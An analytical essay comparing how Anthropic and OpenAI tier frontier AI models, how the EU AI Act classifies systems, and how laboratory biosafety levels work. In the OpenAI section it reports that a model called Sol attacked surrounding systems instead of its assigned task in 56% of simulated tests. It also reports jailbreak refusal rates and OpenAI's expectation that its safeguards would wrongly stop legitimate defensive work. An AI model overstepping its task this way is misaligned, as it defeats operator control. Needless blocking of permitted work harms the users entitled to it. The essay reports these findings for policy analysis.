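Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI systems that do AI research. The danger is that such systems could speed up the development of their successors, so that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready. Anthropic has revised the definition repeatedly:

| Version | What the threshold meant |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
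| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified to mean twice the progress in AI capabilities, and not twice the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarified to exclude cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be |

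The April clarification matters because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power, so researchers who get twice as much done may not double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if developers achieve that gain in a single year.

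The July revision addressed a different case, in which AI progress would have slowed by half without help from AI, but AI doubles it and so keeps the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this should not count as meeting the threshold, even though AI is making a dramatic difference, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a feedback loop in which faster progress leads to even faster progress. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

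Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November 2026.

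Outside reviewers have found Anthropic's judgements here hard to confirm. Anthropic argued in its first risk report, in February 2026, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

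The disagreement was over the very small gap between an acceleration of 1.97 times and the threshold of two. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated the 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's wider study in the autumn did not settle the matter, because its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 (discussed in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

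Readers cannot easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but because of the redactions, outsiders have to trust METR and Anthropic on the threshold where the measurements are most disputed.

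On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. According to a document dated 9 November about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

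Relying on expectations makes sense for this danger because evidence of faster progress appears only after the research has sped up, and Anthropic has acknowledged that in the past it didn't notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But the decision shows how far the threshold has moved from sorting models. It now describes the pace of a whole company's research, and it isn't obvious which model, if any, moves into a higher tier as a result. This matters for outside review because, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, a review is compulsory only if a report covers a particular model that has crossed the threshold.

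The policy ties several safeguards to this threshold. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and an internal team better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its public reward programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the jailbreak goal for its biological weapons classifiers in October 2026, a month before it declared the threshold met.

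At the end of November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3 allows such a pause but contains no general pledge to make one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls halting AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

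### OpenAI's two levels and the Astra case

OpenAI simplified its scheme in April 2025 by cutting the number of levels from four to two. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company also promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework did not commit the company to much.

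OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later it was dealing with one that might be Critical. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

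On 7 August, after a few days of promising results from Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

It is hard to tell how much of the wider slowdown came from the classification. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI attributed the slower pace to the incident, the Astra results and rapid progress in its research.

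By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than the earlier model Sol on this version too, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

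Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective "sandbox" and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are impressive, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described successes against only a few, so deciding whether Astra met the threshold still required judgement.

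OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about hacking in 25 days, while Anthropic's uncertainty about biology lasted well over a year, partly because hacking is much easier to test. A developer can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, and a working attack is direct evidence of the dangerous ability, but nobody can responsibly let a novice build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps.

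OpenAI planned a release despite the model's Critical status, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, both from malicious users and from the model acting without authorisation. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI added other layers of protection, including classifiers and monitoring. In simulated tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol without its usual safeguards attempted such attacks 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

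OpenAI accepted that this caution would cause some false positives. The company warned that its systems might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

The Astra case also showed that OpenAI's framework had fallen behind its models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and promised to develop it to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the April 2025 framework seems to remain in force.

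### When most new models are in the upper tier

Precautionary assignment protects against false negatives while the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI tightened security for Astra more than three weeks before it was sure that the model needed it. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker rules during those weeks. The precaution would have had some value even if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, because OpenAI did not know that in advance.

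If developers can never rule out the danger, every new frontier model goes into the upper tier and stays there. In the earlier cost example, if sorting flags every item, it costs 101 per item, compared with 100 for uniform protection. The extra 1 is for a test that no longer changes how any item is treated. The tier may still separate new models from older and smaller ones, but the most capable models all get the same protection.

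If all new frontier models are dangerous enough to belong in the same tier, they should all have its safeguards, and a developer could save effort by skipping the test. But nobody can then tell from the tier alone which model is the most dangerous. A model that barely reaches OpenAI's Critical level has the same label as one that can do far more, because there is no level above Critical.

Adding a higher tier can restore the distinction between models for a while. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons does this for models already over its first weapons threshold. A higher tier works only if developers can test for it better than they could for the lower one. In biology, the higher threshold looks harder to test for because it concerns weapons that don't yet exist.

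Developers have also begun to sort users within a tier. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more users through a programme for defenders, and to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers. Once most models are in the same tier, distinguishing between users is more useful to these companies than distinguishing between models. Users can also be misclassified, because an attacker can pretend to be a defender.

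Defenders of capability thresholds can point to several achievements. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better safeguards, such as the increasingly accurate classifiers it built to meet the ASL-3 standard. The work became a priority because staff knew they could not launch certain models without these protections. Anthropic also found that it could implement the whole ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with comparable safety policies.

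Anthropic has an interest in crediting its policy for the classifiers, and nobody knows what it would have built without it. The claim is still plausible, because the classifiers address a specific requirement in the policy. It also suggests that a threshold can be useful even when the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it, because the prospect of crossing it may be enough to make the company build safeguards.

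But placing a model in the right tier does not guarantee that its safeguards work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result.

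## Sorting systems by use: the EU AI Act

Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, the EU AI Act mostly sorts AI systems by their intended use, which a company can usually state before running any tests. This avoids the kind of uncertainty Anthropic faced in biology, but it makes a system's tier depend on how someone, usually the provider, describes its purpose. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

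*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the tiers to an abstract judgement by EU lawmakers and the European Commission, the EU's executive, about which kinds of use are risky. The resulting criteria are often too general to settle a particular case, so providers, and sometimes deployers (the organisations that use the systems), must assess part of the risk themselves.

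### The path a provider follows

A provider first checks whether its product is an AI system. The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that lists job applications in order of arrival doesn't infer anything, so it isn't covered. The Act also leaves out military systems and some research.

Article 5 bans certain AI practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

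If no ban applies, the provider checks whether the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can qualify. Under the first, the system must be a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. AI that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger could qualify this way.

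The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system built for a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own compliance. At present, biometric systems are the only ones on that list that may need an outside body to check them.

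Article 50 adds transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, generated images and text must carry a mark that software can detect, and deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. For all other systems, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

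### Changing what a recruitment tool does

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, predicts how well each applicant would do the job, and ranks them. Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so this tool is high-risk. The table shows how the tool's category would probably change if the company changed what it does.

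| What the tool does | Likely category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lists applications in order of arrival | Outside the Act | It follows a fixed rule and infers nothing |
| Infers applicants' emotions from video interviews | Banned | Emotion recognition in the workplace |
| Ranks applicants by predicted performance | High-risk | Annex III covers it, and it profiles people |
| Copies details from CVs into a standard form | Exempt from high-risk status | Narrow procedural task, if it evaluates nobody |
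| Answers applicants' questions about the job in a chat | Transparency duties | People need to know that they are talking to AI |
| Finds free times for interviews | No specific duties | Pure logistics |

The second row depends on what counts as a workplace, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices define to include recruitment. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

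Small changes can move a tool between rows. If the form-filling tool gains a column that scores how well each CV matches the job, it evaluates applicants and becomes high-risk. The scheduling tool would also become high-risk if it offered the best interview times to the applicants it considered most promising.

Adding human involvement to a system doesn't necessarily change its risk category. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 20 at the top of the ranking, the software has in effect rejected the other 980. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft position that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement can still help show that a tool does only preparatory work.

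Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), forbidding use in recruitment in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The draft also treats a system sold for almost any purpose as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its application or excludes high-risk uses. This could bring many general-purpose assistants into the high-risk tier, even though most of their users only want help with tasks like writing emails.

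An employer can also change the category of a system it bought. If it takes a general assistant that was not high-risk and sets it up to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. A small business could easily take on these duties without knowing it.

Splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts is unlikely to keep it out of the high-risk tier. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft exempts a component only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The form-filling tool might therefore lose its exemption if it were one stage of a system that then ranks the applicants.

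### How providers exempt their own systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its own Annex III system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions. In recruitment, they might work like this:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into structured data.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by tidying the language of a recruiter's written assessment.
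- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. Almost any tool that scores applicants does this, so it is high-risk even if the score is only a small part of the decision. A tool that looks for unusual decisions by recruiters might also be profiling the recruiters.

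The exemption therefore mainly helps tools that handle applications without judging applicants. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes from the draft guidelines that the exemption offers employers only "limited relief".

Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance. The provider documents its assessment before the system goes on the market, registers the system in an EU database, and gives the assessment to national authorities if they ask. Most of the database is public, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems are kept in a restricted section.

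According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority that has good reason to doubt the provider's judgement evaluates the system and, if it finds the system to be high-risk, orders the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine if it fails to comply in time, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake may only have to correct it.

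This gives providers a reason to classify their systems too low. In the cost model, the provider pays for the safeguard (c), while job applicants bear most of the loss (L) if the tool treats them unfairly. A provider that counted only its own costs would accept more false negatives than is best overall. Fines reduce the problem, but only if authorities can find the misclassified systems and prove why the provider misclassified them.

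### What the 2026 omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply. These are the changes that matter most for the tiers:

| | Original Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for Annex III uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
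| High-risk rules for Annex I products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Self-exempted systems | Provider documents and registers them | Still both, but the register entry is shorter |
| Safety components | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Machinery | Directly under the Act's high-risk rules | Under machinery law, which must gain matching requirements by August 2028 |
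| Banned practices | Eight | Adds AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must ensure a sufficient level | Organisations must take measures to support it |

The Commission originally proposed abolishing registration for self-exempted systems. A document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes the aim as "reducing the registration burden" on providers whose systems do only narrow or procedural tasks. The final law keeps registration because it "remains crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but it drops two items that the original Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), required in the entry. These were a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk and a list of the countries where it was available.

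Outsiders will still see which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not its reasoning. A journalist could learn that a provider claims its recruitment tool performs a narrow procedural task, but would have to judge from the tool's stated purpose whether the claim is plausible. Authorities can still demand full assessments, but they have to decide which ones to ask for, and the two deleted items would have helped them choose. This part of the simplification seems to save very little work, because a provider that has already written an assessment could summarise it with almost no effort.

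The new dates have a larger effect. The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before its deadline, unless its design later changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. If a company first sells its ranking tool in November 2027, it could sell the unchanged tool to another private employer in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor's identical tool would have to meet them if it entered the market in January 2028. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

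This exemption makes a system's date of sale matter more than its risk, at least for a few years. Companies update most software often, so many older systems may eventually come under the rules. But a provider might put off a significant improvement to keep its exemption, which would be bad if the improvement made the tool fairer.

The new definition of a safety component should make the Annex I route easier to follow. AI that only shortens waiting times for a lift is not a safety component, but it counts as one if a fault in it could injure passengers, whatever the manufacturer calls it. Providers now have to consider how a system could fail as well as what it is for, which brings the category closer to the real risk.

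The new bans are unusual because they can depend on safeguards. A tool made for producing sexual images of real people without their consent is banned outright. A general image generator is banned only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. Adequate filters move the generator out of the top tier, much as Caputo and colleagues suggest a good safeguard should. But a ranking tool stays high-risk however well its provider tests it for bias. The new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

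The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

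### How reliably people classify systems

Before the Act became law, the Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, tested drafts of the law on 106 AI systems used in business. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of its sample was therefore between 18% and 58%, depending on how many of the unclear systems were high-risk.

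That doesn't prove the Commission wrong about AI systems in general, because the sample was not random and the final Act differs from the drafts, especially in its exemptions. The 40% is more informative than the 18%, because it measures how often people who had studied the law closely could not apply it to ordinary business software. A cautious company that treated every unclear system as high-risk would have put more than half of the sample in that tier.

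Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that leads users through the categories in the Act's final text. They studied its use by 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven first used it on real AI projects while researchers watched, and the other 67 then used it alone.

Several people in the first group misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse instead of the intended use when checking whether a system was banned. Others had trouble deciding whether their product was an AI system or contained a "safety component", a term that some product laws define differently. Only half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the questionnaire without help. In the second group, 21 of the 67 people reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether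 product safety law required an outside assessment. The answer can depend on the details of about 20 laws.

These results come from volunteers at one large industrial company, so they may not apply to small firms, which would probably have less legal help. The researchers also did not measure how often people reached the right answer. They collected their data before the Commission published guidance on the definition of an AI system, and the omnibus has since changed the definition of a safety component. Both may have cleared up some of the confusion, but the question about product safety laws is still hard.

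Software could do some of this work. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an automated classifier on written scenarios. The classifier found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were in fact high-risk. The scenarios were generated for the test, so real products with vague or changing purposes would probably be harder to classify. The line between limited and minimal risk was less clear, and a few keywords could change which of the two categories a scenario fell into.

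None of these studies shows how often independent experts agree about the same real system. The nearest evidence comes from a different task in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), where four raters sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three types. Their agreement was 0.69, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, and was lowest on which requirements concerned risks specific to AI. The raters were sorting fixed legal sentences, so people probably wouldn't agree much more about products they know only from the maker's description.

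Nobody therefore knows the cost model's catch rate (s) or false positive rate (f) for the Act's main sorting process. Researchers could estimate them by giving several trained classifiers the same random sample of registered systems, without telling them what the providers had decided. The register could supply the self-exempted systems once it is in use. It would not include systems that providers wrongly judged to be outside Annex III, because nobody has to register those as exempt.

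### Fixed lists or case-by-case assessment

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports sorting by risk but argues that important parts of the Act fail to do it. The Act's lists of high-risk systems are closed, so a system with a listed use is presumed high-risk even if it can do little harm, while a dangerous system missing from the lists avoids the high-risk duties. Ebers also objects that lawmakers had little empirical evidence for their choices.

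The point about evidence seems right, and the Act partly allows for it. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year, and it can add or remove uses and change the conditions for self-exemption. But any use it adds must belong to one of the eight existing areas. Covering a danger in a new area requires new legislation, which can take years, although lawmakers added the bans on sexual images less than two years after the Act came into force.

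The legal scholar Gil Gasiola criticises as misleading the familiar picture of the Act as a pyramid, with a few banned practices at the top and a wide base of harmless systems. One problem is that the Act's categories can overlap, unlike the levels of a pyramid. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers would be high-risk and also subject to transparency duties. A provider that checks for only one category could therefore miss some of its duties. The number of levels is also uncertain. The Commission counts four, while *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* counts three, because it does not treat transparency as a level of risk.

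Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object to static categories and propose assessing concrete scenarios instead. Their method, which comes from research on climate risk, considers the source of the harm, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, what people are doing to reduce the risk, and how these factors affect one another.

The method could separate two uses that the Act classes as high-risk. In the first, a shop might use a ranking tool to hire one assistant, with the owner still reading every application. In the second, most large employers in a region might use the same tool, which consistently marks down people who have taken time off to care for children. The second use could do far more harm, because those people may be unable to find work anywhere near home, while the shop's applicants can try the shop next door.

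But a tier based on scenarios would be hard for a provider to predict. The ranking tool might start in a low tier and move up as more employers bought it, so the provider would not know what to build until it knew how well the product would sell. Someone would also have to choose the scenarios, and a provider with a stake in the result might choose mild ones. Many people in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had trouble with a questionnaire, and they would probably find an open-ended risk assessment harder.

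The best argument for lists is that anyone can check what they cover. A recruitment software company can read Annex III and learn that it needs to comply, and so can its customers and competitors. In the cost model, a fixed list reduces the cost of sorting (k) but wrongly flags more harmless systems (f). The Commission's original proposal in 2021 did not let providers exempt their own Annex III systems. Adding that exemption reduced false positives but brought back the judgement that lists are supposed to avoid. Lawmakers who want fewer false positives might do better to write narrower uses into the list than to give providers more discretion.

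Supporters of the omnibus also argue that the burden had become too heavy. Companies were due to follow the high-risk rules before they had the technical standards showing them how. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard by October 2026. Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

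Some delay was reasonable, because it makes little sense to require a safeguard that companies don't yet know how to provide. But the missing standards do not show that the Act put the wrong systems in the high-risk tier. The delay also means that job applicants and others whom these systems assess will wait another 16 months for protection that lawmakers had already decided they needed. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), Uuk reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

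### Rights in every tier

Some critics think better sorting would not be enough. Before the Commission published its proposal, the digital rights group Access Now argued in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021) that people have the same rights whatever the level of risk, so the protection of those rights should not depend on a system's category. For example, a job applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination even if the software is labelled low-risk.

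*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) adds that risk regulation tends to focus on harms that people can measure and add up. It is less good at addressing injuries to dignity or compensating the particular person who was hurt. It also tends to assume that people will use the technology and that only its faults remain to be fixed. The Act's bans do not make this last assumption, but its high-risk rules fit the description well. Most of them set out how a provider must build and check a system, and few give anything directly to the person the system assesses.

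One reply is that data protection and discrimination law also apply to AI in every tier. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system still has to comply with other legislation whatever its classification under the AI Act, so a provider that correctly exempts its form-filling tool is still barred from discriminating.

People can use those rights only if they know something has gone wrong. The Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk Annex III system makes or helps to make a decision about them, and it gives people a right to an explanation if the decision significantly affects them. Neither rule covers a system that its provider has exempted. Suppose the form-filling tool fails to copy an applicant's degree, and a recruiter then rejects the applicant for lacking one. The applicant may have a right under data protection law to have the error corrected, but is unlikely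 to learn of the error. If the provider was wrong to exempt the tool, the applicant loses the notice and explanation that might have revealed it.

One provision of the omnibus addresses the harm that lower-tier systems can do to rights. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they needed it to find and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to other systems, under strict conditions, because they can also produce biased results. For example, a tool that assesses permit applications could effectively shut some groups out of a public service. The new rule permits these checks but does not require them.

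The rights-based objection is more convincing for some duties than for others. Full technical documentation for every spam filter would cost a great deal and protect almost nobody. Telling people that AI helped to process their application costs much less, and it would help them most where a provider had put the tool in the wrong tier. A common minimum could therefore include notice and a way to correct errors, with the expensive duties kept for high-risk systems. Too many notices might lead people to ignore them all, so the minimum would need a limit. For example, it could cover only systems used in decisions about individuals.

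## Sorting laboratories and data: biosafety levels

Laboratory biosafety sorts by both capability and use, considering how dangerous a microbe is and what someone plans to do with it. There is also a patchy record of the infections and escapes that happened despite its tiers.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

A risk group is a rating of a biological agent, such as a virus or a bacterium. Group 1 agents are unlikely to make a healthy adult ill. Group 2 agents can cause disease, but it is rarely serious and often treatable. Agents in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or deadly disease, which may be treatable in group 3 but usually isn't in group 4.

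A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of practices, equipment and building features for a laboratory. Each level adds to the one below it:

| Level | Typical agents | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Basic good practice, such as washing hands, cleaning surfaces and keeping food out |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, training with pathogens, eye protection, and a safety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure with filtered air) for work that might splash or create a fine spray |
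| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious disease when someone inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Safety cabinets for all open work, controlled airflow, two sets of doors, respirators where necessary |
| BSL-4 | Deadly agents that usually have no treatment, such as Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, an isolated zone with its own air system, a shower on the way out |

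Biosafety levels "correlate with but do not equate to" risk groups, according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*. A higher group usually means a higher level, but a risk assessment determines how closely the two match for a particular agent. HIV is in group 3 in the US, for example, but hospital laboratories can test patients' blood for it at BSL-2 because it doesn't spread through the air. Researchers who grow the virus in large volumes work at BSL-3.

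The assessor first considers how the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect someone, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The assessor then looks at the experiment, since spinning, blending or spraying a sample can put the agent into the air, needles can inject it into a worker's hand, and a larger volume means more of it can spill. The assessor also considers how well trained the staff are and what condition the building is in.

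The levels are less binding than they may sound. American laboratories take them from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a training presentation, Michigan State University tells its staff that the book is a set of best practices and that "there are no BMBL police". Other rules do bind laboratories that take NIH grants or hold the most dangerous agents.

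### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

Many countries base their biosafety rules on a manual published by the World Health Organization (WHO). Earlier editions described risk groups and biosafety levels together. According to the *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), this led to the misconception that an agent's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level.

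That misconception can waste a lot of money. A clinic in a poor country that only tests killed samples of a group 3 agent might think it needs a BSL-3 facility, which it could not afford to maintain, and so do no testing at all. A laboratory could also make the opposite error by spraying a group 2 agent into the air and assuming that the usual BSL-2 practices are enough. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people did rapid tests outside laboratories, while growing the same virus required much stronger protection (WHO, 2021).

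The fourth edition replaces the link between group and level with three sets of safeguards. Core requirements apply to all work with biological agents and include good technique, training, protective clothing, waste treatment and an emergency plan. If these requirements don't make the risk acceptable, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" that address the particular danger. A very small amount of work, such as experiments with pathogens that no longer exist in the wild, needs "maximum containment".

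The manual gives examples of how the safeguards vary with the task. The agent in all of these is infectious in small doses, spreads through the air and responds to treatment:

| Task | Risk before safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a killed sputum sample | Very low | Core requirements |
| Looking at a sputum smear under a microscope | Low | Core requirements |
| Growing the agent on solid media to test antibiotics | Medium | Core, plus respirators |
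| Growing less than 50 ml to study strains, some of them resistant | High | Core, plus a safety cabinet |
| Growing more than 10 litres for animals to inhale | High | Core, plus a safety cabinet and respirators |

The last two tasks get the same rating although one involves at least 200 times as much material as the other. Cox criticised risk matrices for this coarseness, and the WHO uses a matrix of likelihood and consequence. But the rating doesn't determine the safeguards, so the assessor can still ask for more safeguards for the last task. The WHO also tells laboratories to keep professional judgement in the process.

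The WHO still sorts by risk, but it has added common minimum requirements with a more flexible structure above them. These requirements are demanding because most laboratory infections come from human error and poor technique, which can happen at any level. The WHO argues that even the best-engineered laboratory "is only as good as its least competent worker". It also warns that safeguards can create dangers. Several layers of protective clothing make a worker clumsier and are harder to take off without contamination, so giving everyone the strongest protection could make some tasks less safe.

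This flexibility makes the scheme harder to check than a fixed list, as with Anthropic's move from required controls to safety arguments. The WHO accepts that results may vary considerably between laboratories and lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, beyond what national law requires. But it says a laboratory must not accept more risk just because it lacks money for safeguards. This rule is hard to enforce on an organisation that sets its own limit, as Anthropic's critics have said about AI developers. The US still uses its four biosafety levels.

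### Infections and escapes

The most useful count of laboratory infections is in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), which draws on journals, incident databases and online reports. It lists 309 infections and eight deaths. Agents in risk group 2 caused 81% of the infections, group 3 caused 13%, and group 4 caused 1%. The rest came from agents with no risk group or one that varied by country. About 69% of the infections resulted from procedural errors, such as sniffing a culture dish or failing to wash hands after taking off gloves.

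The same review found 16 escapes, in which a pathogen got out of its containment. The proportions were very different, with 12 of the 16 involving group 3 agents. Three of these were escapes of the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004, the worst of which caused 11 cases in Beijing. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* traces another of the three, in Taiwan, to a laboratory at BSL-4, the highest level.

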